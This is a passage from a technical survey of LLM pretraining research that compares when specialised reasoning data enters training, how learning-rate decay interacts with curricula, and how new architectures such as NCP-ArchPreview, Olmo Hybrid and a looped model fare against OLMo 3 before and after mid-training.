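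*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the data company DatologyAI, describes a similar comparison with much smaller datasets. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from one of three 300-million-token specialised sets (mathematical proofs, chemistry or music notation). They then fine-tuned each model on its specialised set until further passes stopped lowering the loss on held-out text.

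The baseline could therefore repeat the data for as long as that helped, but it began to overfit after about five passes and never caught up. For proofs, early exposure lowered the final loss by 1.5% and raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH by up to 6 points. When the music set made up 5% of pre-training data, the model repeated it 33 times but still overfitted less in fine-tuning than the baseline. The researchers think the surrounding web text kept the model from memorising the small set.

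The result reversed with less data. For a 30-million-token music set, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of training, at 1% of the mixture, beat mixing it in from the start. The late run also beat a full-length run in which music made up 0.1% of 200 billion tokens. Both runs trained on 200 million tokens of music, counting repeats, so the number of repetitions can't fully explain the result.

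*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of why including a small share of post-training data in pre-training can matter. In its simplified setting, features that occur only in the post-training data have a strength $\beta$ there and zero in web text. If that data makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of pre-training, their strength becomes $\alpha\beta$, and the model learns them once this passes a threshold. Without early exposure, longer pre-training never helps. The synthetic word problems in the previous section showed a threshold of this kind, between 0.1% and 1% of the data.

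### Start time and mixture weight

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, kept the amount of reasoning data fixed and changed only when it entered. They trained a 150-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps on mathematical web text, with problems and solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2 making up 20% of all tokens. A later start meant a higher share afterwards:

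| Steps before reasoning data | Share afterwards | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.744 |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.754 |
| 4,000 | 33% | 1.771 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 1.853 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 2.411 |

Huang and colleagues recommend including reasoning data from the beginning, but adding it after 40% of the run raised the loss by only 0.027. In a separate experiment, the same 20% mixture reached a loss of 1.608, so other details of the set-up mattered more than that delay. The loss rose much more when the model trained only on OpenMathInstruct-2. The researchers used just 277 million tokens of that dataset, so the model saw them repeatedly in quick succession. The late runs also kept the original learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate was falling, as it usually is, the late data produced smaller updates.

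The same problem affects Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. At some point they mixed in specialised data, and at the end they fine-tuned each model on a small target dataset. These are the losses for the 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over five fine-tuning seeds:

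| Mid-training data | Python code, after fine-tuning on it | GSM8K, after fine-tuning on it | C4, after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Code (20%) | 1.888 | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 2.175 | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| FLAN instructions (5%) | 2.174 | 0.942 | 3.135 |
| Better web text (20%) | 2.175 | 0.943 | 3.137 |

Mid-training on code improved performance on code tasks, and mid-training on mathematics did the same for mathematics tasks, while the other mixtures made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues found that a mixture helped more when its token frequencies were closer to the target dataset's than C4's were. They describe mid-training as a bridge between web text and the fine-tuning data.

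However, the mixtures differed greatly in size. Code entered after about 13 billion tokens and mathematics after 42 billion, while FLAN and the better web text were added only after 84 billion. The models trained on roughly 23 billion tokens of code and 10 billion of mathematics but only 2 billion of FLAN. The lack of benefit from FLAN also seems to conflict with OLMo 2, where instruction data raised the GSM8K score by 17.5 points. But OLMo 2 ran that test straight after mid-training, whereas every model here was fine-tuned first, which would teach the answer format anyway.

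Liu and colleagues trained the 70- and 160-million-parameter models to separate the effect of start time from that of mixture weight. They made code 10% to 80% of the mixture, starting at points between 12 and 105 billion tokens into training. A mixture with 80% code gave the lowest loss on Python after fine-tuning when the code started earliest, but was much worse than one with 10% when it started latest.

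Using a larger share of code didn't make up for adding it late. The loss was lower with 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens than with 30% starting at 84 billion, although the later run included about 13 billion tokens of code and the earlier one under 9 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt as training goes on, which they call a "plasticity window". The falling learning rate could explain much of this. It followed a cosine schedule in every run, and if that schedule ended near zero, the rate was down to about a quarter of its peak at 84 billion tokens and below a tenth at 105 billion.

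### Forgetting

The main argument for putting good data last is that a model can forget earlier text as pre-training continues. It can also forget general text during fine-tuning. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) retrained the 1B OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens with test material scattered through the run. The probability of a batch of text rose sharply right after the model trained on it, but much of that gain then faded. By the end of training, including benchmark questions four times had raised the score on them by only about one point, while including them 144 times had raised it by 19. Marked text from late in the run was easier to detect in the finished model.

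Liu and colleagues studied the second kind. Let $J_P$ be the loss on web text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, they show that the increase in web loss is at most

$$-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\nabla J_P(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla J_T(\theta_k)\;+\;L\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0)-J_T^{*}\bigr)$$

where $L$ limits how sharply $J_P$ can curve and $J_T^{*}$ is the lowest possible fine-tuning loss. The first term is large when steps that improve the target task make web text less predictable. The second is large when the model starts far from the target. Mid-training on similar data reduces the second term because fine-tuning has less left to do. Since this is only an upper limit, it shows why forgetting could fall but doesn't guarantee it.

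In the experiments, forgetting usually fell when the mid-training data matched the fine-tuning target. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the loss on C4 was 0.116 lower with mathematics in mid-training than without. With code, it was slightly higher.

Mid-training also did better than continued pre-training, which here means switching entirely to specialised data. For the 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Python, code loss was 2.134 with mid-training and 2.219 with continued pre-training, and C4 loss was 5.079 and 5.369 respectively. A lack of code can't explain the worse result, because the continued run trained on about 45 billion tokens of code, twice as many as the mid-training run. But it switched to code after 83 billion tokens, while mid-training began after 13 billion, so it started on code at a much lower learning rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit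 came from keeping web text in the mixture.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* tests whether adding general text during fine-tuning can replace early exposure. The added text slowed overfitting, but a baseline fine-tuned with 10% general text still performed much worse than a model that had early exposure and was fine-tuned without general text.

### Good data and small updates

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that the learning rate acts as a hidden weight on each training sample. In its simplest form, an update is

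$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient from the current batch. Halving $\eta_t$ halves the change that this batch makes to the weights. A lower rate reduces the random part of the gradient, but it reduces the useful part by the same factor.

The table compares the average learning rate for the best tenth of the data when it comes last in training with the average when it is shuffled through the whole run. Both cases assume a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻³. Luo and colleagues used the first row's peak and final rates in their experiments.

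| Schedule | Average rate if shuffled | Average rate in last tenth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, ending at 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Cosine, ending at 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
| Constant | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 1 |

These ratios overstate the loss from late placement because they ignore forgetting. The usual optimizer, AdamW, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step by a factor that depends on a constant $\lambda$. An update made at step $t$ therefore enters the final weights, after $T$ steps, multiplied by

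$$c_t=\eta_t\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_s\lambda)$$

At a constant learning rate, $c_t$ grows steadily towards the end, so the last data count most. When the rate $\eta_t$ decays, its fall can outweigh that growth. This fits the finding by Bergsma and colleagues that code-rich text worked best just before a sharp drop in the rate. For ordinary shuffled data, averaging over many late updates is useful. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why a linear decay to zero beat the common decay to 10% of the peak.

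Luo and colleagues tested the argument on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text from low to high quality by an automatic classifier's scores. At a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on high-quality text compared with shuffling. The advantage almost disappeared with WSD and was smaller still with cosine decay.

Their remedy is to keep the learning rate high and average the last six checkpoints, which removes some of the noise that decay would otherwise remove. They tested it in a two-phase run with ordinary web text first and better text second. These are the average scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks:

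| Data order | Decay, no averaging | Constant rate, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled within each phase | 47.49 | 47.71 |
| Sorted across both phases | 48.01 | 48.69 |

The full remedy added 1.2 points. Sorting only the second, high-quality phase gave no benefit, with or without the remedy. Combining averaging with a milder learning-rate decay, to about a third of the peak, gave the best results, 1.64 points above shuffling with normal decay.

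These are small gains on small models, and none of the eight benchmarks is a dedicated mathematics test. Luo and colleagues' explanation of the averaging is also doubtful. They say that their moving average favours later checkpoints, which were trained on better data. But their formula gives the oldest of the six checkpoints a weight of $0.8^5$, or 33%, and the newest 20%. A plain average worked equally well.

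Some later work supports keeping the learning rate high. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose developers sorted the data within each source, resumed training at a constant rate and averaged the late checkpoints. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 1- and 8-billion-parameter models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning than models trained with it. Comparing only base models can therefore overstate the benefit of decay.

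### Learning dynamics under a curriculum

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, found evidence that changing the order of the data changes what a model trains on at each stage of learning, but doesn't send it through different stages. They trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, changing only the order of the passages between runs. Three curricula sorted the passages by how early people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are.

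They then fitted a statistical model to measurements of the weights, such as their overall size, to divide training into phases. All the orders passed through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. They also measured the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal B=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2}$$

where $G$ is the average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance between batches. A high value means that individual batches disagree about how to change the weights. In models of up to 70 million parameters, random order tended to give noisier gradients than the curricula. In models of up to 160 million, it also led to a late deterioration in the output layer. By 410 million parameters these differences had mostly gone.

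In a small model, sorting the training text from varied verbs to repetitive ones removed most of the accuracy advantage of the opposite order. But sorting also changed when each source appeared. For example, the word-frequency curriculum put much of the code early because code contains many rare words. So the experiment can't separate the effect of language difficulty from that of text type. It also did not test mathematical reasoning.

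The order of training data can improve a model even when the data itself stays the same. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the text that a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a model on it again. That model beat one trained on an ordinary random sample, but not the one trained on the text in curriculum order.

Models also learn some material late even without a curriculum. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports when models learned individual tokens from a uniform mixture. On average, they learned code last, and reasoning text later than general language. This could mean that early reasoning data is partly wasted or that a model needs a long time to learn from it, but the order of learning alone doesn't show which.

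### Where the studies conflict

The results look contradictory until one compares what "late" meant in each experiment and whether the learning rate was falling:

| Study | Late placement | Equal amounts of specialised data | Learning rate | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akter and colleagues | fine-tuning only | no | falling | early |
| *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 300M-token sets | fine-tuning only | no | falling | early |
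| *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 30M-token set | last 10% of pre-training | yes, in one run | falling | late |
| Huang and colleagues | last 20–90% of pre-training | yes | kept from full run | early |
| Liu and colleagues | last 18% of pre-training | no | falling | early |
| *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* | end of second phase | yes | falling throughout | early |
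| The same | end of second phase | yes | constant | late |
| Luo and colleagues | sorted by quality | yes | constant | late |

The learning rate explains most of the conflict. The strongest evidence is the reversal that *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* reports with equal amounts of mathematics, which occurred in both dense and mixture-of-experts models. The learning rate also helps explain why Liu and colleagues, whose rate fell throughout, found pure specialised data worse than a mixture. In the later experiments, pure mathematics at the end did better even when the rate began to fall as soon as the mathematics entered.

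*Front-Loading Reasoning* doesn't contradict OLMo 2, which had too little mathematics data to follow the same recipe. Making mathematics 20% of the first stage would have taken 73 passes over OLMo 2's mathematics pool. A developer with hundreds of billions of reasoning tokens can use them throughout training, but one with ten billion has to either make them a very small share of the whole mixture or concentrate them in a short stage.

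The studies also differ in the type of data they used and how they measured success. Sorting web pages by quality is a much smaller change than adding worked solutions, and several studies measured only loss.

The findings on model size are harder to reconcile. Elgaar and Amiri found that the benefits of ordering the training data shrank as models grew, while in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* the benefit of early specialised data grew from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. This may be because Elgaar and Amiri used each passage once, and their curricula mostly reduced problems caused by having too few parameters. The other experiments repeated a small dataset many times. Larger models memorise such data more easily during fine-tuning, so they have more to gain from seeing it earlier, mixed with other text.

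## Comparing two architectures under the OLMo 3 curriculum

Most experiments on staged curricula keep the model fixed and change its data. When researchers instead train two different models on the same curriculum, the data mixture cannot explain a difference in loss. Ai2 made this practical by releasing the training data of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), by the Intern-NCP Team at Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model that went through the same two stages as OLMo 3 7B, with 5.73 trillion tokens in the first stage and 100 billion in mid-training.

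The new model had lower loss after both stages. Its benchmark lead was clear after the first stage but small after mid-training. The team also tried three versions of mid-training, and those with lower training loss scored worse.

### A large lead that mid-training narrowed

NCP stands for "next concept prediction". The model splits the 32 layers of OLMo 3 7B into two halves and puts eight extra layers between them. It averages the first half's outputs over each group of four tokens into one vector, called a concept. The extra layers predict the next concept as a blend of entries from a learned vocabulary, and the second half uses that prediction to help predict the next tokens. Because the extra layers process only a quarter as many positions, they make the model 25% deeper with about 6% more computation. The team also added learned connections that let each layer use the outputs of many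 earlier layers.

The new model is trained with additional loss terms for the concepts, but the comparison with OLMo 3 uses only next-token loss. Both models are evaluated on the same text with the same tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable. At the end of the first stage, the new model's loss was 0.091 lower, which corresponds to a geometric-mean probability about 10% higher for the correct token. It had reached OLMo 3's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens. At the end of mid-training, its loss was 0.027 lower.

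| Benchmark | OLMo 3, first stage | NCP, first stage | OLMo 3, mid-training | NCP, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 | 46.59 | 49.04 | 56.98 | 57.57 |
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 20.79 | 24.54 | 55.63 | 57.39 |
| GSM8K | 39.27 | 45.26 | 79.68 | 83.02 |
| MATH-500 | 12.52 | 14.48 | 43.44 | 43.91 |
| Code (6 tests) | 25.15 | 27.79 | 39.42 | 38.77 |
| HumanEval | 27.10 | 31.38 | 49.31 | 45.62 |
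| MMLU | 62.22 | 64.80 | 66.66 | 68.48 |

After the first stage, the new model led on 25 of the 26 benchmarks and tied on the other. After mid-training, it led on 18 and trailed on eight, including four of the six code tests. Its average lead shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59.

The loss gap may be smaller because of the data mixture rather than a decline in the new model's relative performance. Training loss is an average weighted by the mixture, so if the new model's advantage is larger on web text than on mathematics, a mixture with more mathematics will shrink the gap even if nothing else changes.

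A ceiling on benchmark scores explains only part of why the gap between the two models narrowed during mid-training. On GSM8K, the new model's lead over OLMo 3 fell from 5.99 points to 3.34, but its lead grew when measured by relative error: it made 10% fewer errors than OLMo 3 after the first stage and 16% fewer after mid-training. On MATH-500, scores were well below the maximum, yet the lead still fell from 1.96 points to 0.47.

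OLMo 3 and the new model trained on the same mid-training mixture, but OLMo 3 gained 14.3 points on code and the new model gained 11.0. The team suggests that the new model's code performance suffered because code made up only about 10% of the mixture, so a model could fit the mixture better overall while getting worse on code. The low share of code can't explain the difference between the two models without some further reason why it hurt one architecture more.

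### Three versions of mid-training

The team ran three versions of mid-training, V1, V2 and V3, with the same token budget. From V1 to V3, the final training loss improved but the downstream scores fell. During the first stage, loss and scores had improved together, with the average score rising from 39.6 at the earliest checkpoint to 49.0 at the last.

The team attributes the reversal to a mismatch between the mid-training text and the benchmarks. It doesn't publish the contents of the three versions or their losses. It calls the versions "training configurations" in the main text and data recipes in the appendix. If the versions used different mixtures, V3 may have reached the lowest training loss simply because its text was more predictable.

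*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.65-billion-parameter model from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. It was trained in three stages of 4.2 trillion, 1 trillion and 1 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, code and synthetic text in each successive stage. The training loss drops abruptly at both stage boundaries. The learning rate was constant across the first boundary and still at its peak at the second, where its decay to zero began, so the new data must have caused the drops. This is clearer evidence of the effect of new data than MiniLingua's loss curve, where the data and the learning rate changed over the same steps.

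To compare V1, V2 and V3 on equal terms, the Intern-NCP Team built a fixed test text, which it calls a proxy dataset. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus wrote answers to 177,202 prompts from 63 sources, about 100 million tokens in all. The team then measured each model's average loss on the answers, given the prompts. It averaged within each source first so that the largest sources wouldn't dominate. These are the results next to the matching benchmark scores:

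| Measure | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on competition mathematics | 0.574 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| MATH-500 | 43.74 | 41.66 | 37.21 |
| Loss on programming | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.760 |
| HumanEval | 45.60 | 42.19 | 39.96 |
| Loss on academic science | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.906 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 61.84 | 59.85 | 57.72 |
| Loss on logical reasoning | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 63.23 | 62.90 | 60.44 |
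| HellaSwag | 66.40 | 67.30 | 67.25 |

On the fixed text, V1 has the lowest loss and the highest scores, and V3 has the highest loss and the lowest scores. The reversal therefore appears in training loss but disappears when all three models predict the same relevant text.

HellaSwag is the exception, with V2 and V3 scoring almost a point higher than V1 despite doing worse at mathematics and code. They may have trained on more general text and less mathematics. But mathematics is usually more predictable than general text, so such a mixture should have raised the training loss. Checking this explanation would require the recipes.

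The evidence for the proxy is also weaker than it appears in the table. The three versions rank in the same order on every benchmark except HellaSwag, so the proxy's agreement with those benchmarks counts as only one match. A random ordering of three models would match that order one time in six. The team reports an $R^2$ of 0.999 between proxy loss and HumanEval, but this comes from a linear fit to only three points. The team recommends the proxy only for screening recipes in this setting.

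The model that the team compares with OLMo 3 appears to be V1, because its published scores are within 0.2 points of V1's on five of the six benchmarks in both tables. The 0.59-point lead therefore comes from the best of three attempts. V3 scored below OLMo 3 on HumanEval, MATH-500 and the science subjects of MMLU. On MATH-500, the choice of recipe mattered far more than the change of architecture, since V1 and V3 differ by 6.5 points and V1 and OLMo 3 differ by about half a point.

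### Likelihood and accuracy on the same benchmark

Five of the benchmarks have both an accuracy score and a likelihood score. The likelihood score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs for the reference answer, so lower is better. Each cell gives OLMo 3 first and the new model second:

| Benchmark | Bits per byte, first stage | Accuracy, first stage | Bits per byte, mid-training | Accuracy, mid-training |
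|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.405 → 0.400 | 39.27 → 45.26 | 0.356 → 0.381 | 79.68 → 83.02 |
| HumanEval | 0.384 → 0.364 | 27.10 → 31.38 | 0.362 → 0.339 | 49.31 → 45.62 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0.475 → 0.473 | 34.53 → 35.91 | 0.443 → 0.454 | 48.98 → 50.85 |
| MBPP in other languages | 0.437 → 0.434 | 28.67 → 33.96 | 0.402 → 0.426 | 41.64 → 40.85 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.295 → 0.288 | 72.13 → 72.21 | 0.320 → 0.307 | 69.22 → 69.96 |

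After the first stage, the new model is better on both measures in every row. After mid-training, it is better on one measure and worse on the other for GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP. On GSM8K, it gives the reference solutions a lower probability but solves more problems. On HumanEval, it gives the reference programs a higher probability but writes fewer working programs.

The small differences in bits per byte correspond to large differences in the probability of a whole solution. For a 300-byte reference solution, an extra 0.024 bits per byte adds about 7 bits, which makes the solution roughly 150 times less probable.

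The disagreement is possible because a reference solution is only one of many correct answers. Mid-training teaches particular ways of laying out a calculation, and a model that has learned a different layout can assign the reference a low probability and still reach the right number. With code, a model can score well on likelihood and still fail the tests. The likelihood test supplies the correct program up to each token, so an error lowers the score only for that token. When the model writes the program itself, one wrong token can make every test fail.

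HumanEval accuracy and bits per byte also diverged within the first stage. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the new model's accuracy rose from 20.1 to 31.4, while its bits per byte fell only from 0.374 to 0.364, fluctuating between 0.350 and 0.383. Neighbouring checkpoints often differ by 0.01 or more in bits per byte, so the HumanEval gap of 0.023 after mid-training may be partly noise.

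After mid-training, the new model averages 0.763 bits per byte over ten likelihood tests, compared with 0.793 for OLMo 3 (lower is better). However, it is better on only five of the tests and worse on the other five, and DROP alone accounts for 96% of the difference in the averages. DROP has this much influence because scores on it are above 4 bits per byte, about five times as high as on any other test. Without DROP, the two models are practically equal, at 0.387 for the new model and 0.389 for OLMo 3.

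### How well matched the models are

The full-length comparison changes more than the architecture. The new model has more parameters than OLMo 3 7B, and the team trained most of its weights with Muon, a newer optimizer than the AdamW that Ai2 used. Either difference could lower the loss even if concept prediction had no effect. The team also kept OLMo 3's method of normalising attention to stay close to the original, although it caused growing attention scores and gradient spikes under Muon, which may have put the new model at a disadvantage.

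The team ran better-matched tests on the first 200 billion tokens, which is 3.5% of the first stage. It used one training recipe for six models, including ordinary transformers with 32, 34 and 40 layers. The new model had a lower loss than the 34-layer transformer, which uses about the same computation. Its loss was close to that of the 40-layer transformer, which has about the same number of parameters, but not lower. So the new design saves computation at a given size, about 15% in this case, but doesn't reduce loss. The team reports only loss for these runs and has no results for them from mid-training, where loss and accuracy later diverged.

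Much of the improvement may come from the learned connections between layers, which an ordinary transformer can also use, rather than from concept prediction. In a 1-billion-parameter version, these connections lowered the loss by 0.032 with almost no extra computation. At 3 billion parameters, an ordinary transformer with the same kind of connections had a loss only 0.010 higher than the concept model's at equal computation. The two figures come from models of different sizes, and the second is an average over the whole run, so they don't show exactly how much each part contributes.

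Noise matters most for the scores after mid-training. The same first-stage model scores 45.26 on GSM8K in one of the team's tables and 46.78 in another, a difference of 20 questions. The 3.34-point lead on GSM8K after mid-training is about 2.2 standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, so it is probably real for these two models. The 3.69-point deficit on HumanEval is six of its 164 problems, and the HumanEval score moved by up to four points between neighbouring checkpoints during the first stage. With one run per architecture and a choice among three recipes, the 0.59-point lead in the overall average is too small to show that the architecture is better after mid-training.

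### Olmo Hybrid: the code gap changes sign

Ai2 has also made a similar comparison. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of OLMo 3 7B's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. An attention layer looks back at earlier tokens directly, while a Gated DeltaNet layer summarises them in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. The two models are close in size, at 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters. The hybrid finished the first stage with a loss of 2.14 after 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 2.17 for OLMo 3 after 5.9 trillion.

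| Benchmark group | OLMo 3, first stage | Hybrid, first stage | OLMo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

These averages use different tests from the Intern-NCP Team's, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the pattern of gaps can. In both cases, the lead in mathematics shrank by about half or more during mid-training. In code, NCP-ArchPreview went from ahead to behind, while the hybrid went from behind to ahead. Comparing either pair only after the first stage would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which finished base model was better at code.

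The hybrid did worse on code after the first stage despite its lower loss. This is surprising because Merrill and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, hybrids can solve a problem drawn from running code that neither transformers nor purely recurrent models can. The model must track which variable holds which value and then look up an entry in a long list. Being able to represent this computation evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will write better programs.

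The comparison after mid-training is less controlled than the one before it. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size, used a slightly more filtered mixture, and averaged the weights of two mid-training runs on different 100-billion-token samples, as Ai2 had done for the 32B version of OLMo 3. Averaging can change mathematics scores considerably. When Yang and colleagues merged nearby checkpoints during IronLLM's pre-training, the merged model scored 57.85 on GSM8K, compared with 50.34 for the latest single checkpoint. The benefit is usually smaller after the learning rate has decayed, but the hybrid leads by only 1.4 points in mathematics, which these changes could explain.

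As with NCP-ArchPreview, the fully matched experiments are smaller and measure loss. Merrill and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings, then fitted

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap. The difference of 12% is worth more than it seems. To bring the last term down to the same value, the transformer needs $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times as many tokens.

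The advantage is less certain at larger scales. At $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, the fitted curves predict a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid than for the transformer, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

### A looped model with identically trained baselines

In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) avoided the differences in mid-training by training every baseline themselves. Their looped model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and runs each token through those layers up to four times, which adds computation without adding weights. They compared it with an ordinary 24-layer model of the same size and an ordinary 72-layer model with 3.9 billion parameters, which needs as much computation to generate a token as the looped model does with three loops.

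All three models trained on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text and then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with the same data and schedule. The mid-training mixture consisted of instructions and responses, and the models learned to predict only the responses. The looped model's scores are for four loops:

| Test after mid-training | Ordinary, 1.4B | Looped, 1.4B | Ordinary, 3.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
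| GSM8K | 69.14 | 83.32 | 82.79 |
| MATH | 54.10 | 63.80 | 64.54 |
| DROP | 38.59 | 60.57 | 58.57 |
| MMLU | 46.52 | 56.84 | 58.15 |
| HellaSwag | 57.28 | 59.29 | 67.91 |
| LAMBADA | 50.2 | 39.9 | 55.1 |
| WikiText, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.736 |

The looped model beats the ordinary model of its size by 14 points on GSM8K, and the standard errors are about one point, so sampling error can't explain the gap. But the looped model is worse at predicting WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, so ranking the two small models by likelihood on general text would have put them in the wrong order for mathematics. The looped model also matches the 3.9B model on GSM8K despite needing 10% more bits per byte on WikiText.

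Mid-training may have caused this disagreement too. Marchenko and colleagues ran a larger experiment with another tokenizer and data mixture, and tested the models before any instruction-formatted training. After 419 billion tokens, the looped model scored better than its non-looped counterpart on both measures, with 33.8 against 17.0 on GSM8K and 0.725 against 0.744 bits per byte on WikiText. There are no such measurements for the smaller models before mid-training, so the comparison can't prove that mid-training reversed their order on WikiText. That is still a likely explanation, because a model trained only on responses gets little training in predicting encyclopedia articles.

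In the larger experiment, the looped model with three loops was also 11 points behind the 72-layer model on GSM8K. In the smaller experiment, with the same number of loops, it was 1.2 points behind after mid-training. Marchenko and colleagues suggest that mid-training partly explains this smaller gap. The gap between NCP-ArchPreview and OLMo 3 on mathematics narrowed in the same way.

The looped model used four times as much training compute as the ordinary model of its size and 1.4 times as much as the 3.9B model. Each result comes from a single run. The mid-training mixture also included the training questions of GSM8K, MATH and DROP. Every model was trained on them, so including them doesn't in itself favour one model, but an architecture that learns more from them would gain more on these benchmarks than on others.

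In a further experiment, the measured benefit of a looped architecture depended heavily on the training data. Marchenko and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B-Base into a looped model and continued training it on two different mixtures, each time alongside an unconverted copy. On 60 billion tokens of curated instructions, mostly mathematics and code, looping added 4.3 points on GSM8K, 2.2 on MATH and 3.8 on MMLU-Pro. On 84 billion tokens of mostly web text, it added 1.8, 0.1 and 0.5 points on the same benchmarks.

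## Predicting accuracy from loss when the training data differ

When models train on the same text, the one with the lower loss usually scores higher. Du, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) with more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all trained with the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against training loss, and the points for different model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time had about the same accuracy as a large model trained briefly, once both reached the same loss.

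On HellaSwag and similar tests, accuracy rose steadily as the loss fell. On MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never scored above that level, so the evidence on mathematics comes from three long runs.

The relationship between training loss and accuracy holds only for a fixed data distribution. Accuracy on GSM8K depends on how well a model predicts mathematical solutions, while the training loss is an average over the whole corpus. That average can substitute for the loss on mathematics only while the two fall together, as they do when the mixture never changes. Mid-training improves mathematics much faster than everything else and changes which text the average covers, so the same loss no longer implies the same accuracy. Du and colleagues warn that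 losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest evaluating all models on one public text with a correction for vocabulary size.

The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to their corpus. OLMo 2 1B, for example, rose clearly above chance on MMLU only after its anneal.

### How the training corpus moves the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what happens to such curves when the training corpus changes. They compared the loss on ordinary validation text, $L_x$, with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, $L_y$. For any one training set-up, the two followed a shifted power law:

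$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y$$

Here $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that corpus could reach on the two texts, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The law is "shifted" because it relates the losses after subtracting these minimums.

The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers trained models of about 420 million parameters and smaller, and added public models of up to 7 billion. Some were transformers (Llama and GPT) and others were Mamba models, which use a fixed-size state instead of attention. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve:

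| Factor | What they varied | Shift in the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of The Pile | large |
| Tokenizer | vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 | small |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | small |
| Model size | depth and width | negligible |
| Sequence length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | negligible |
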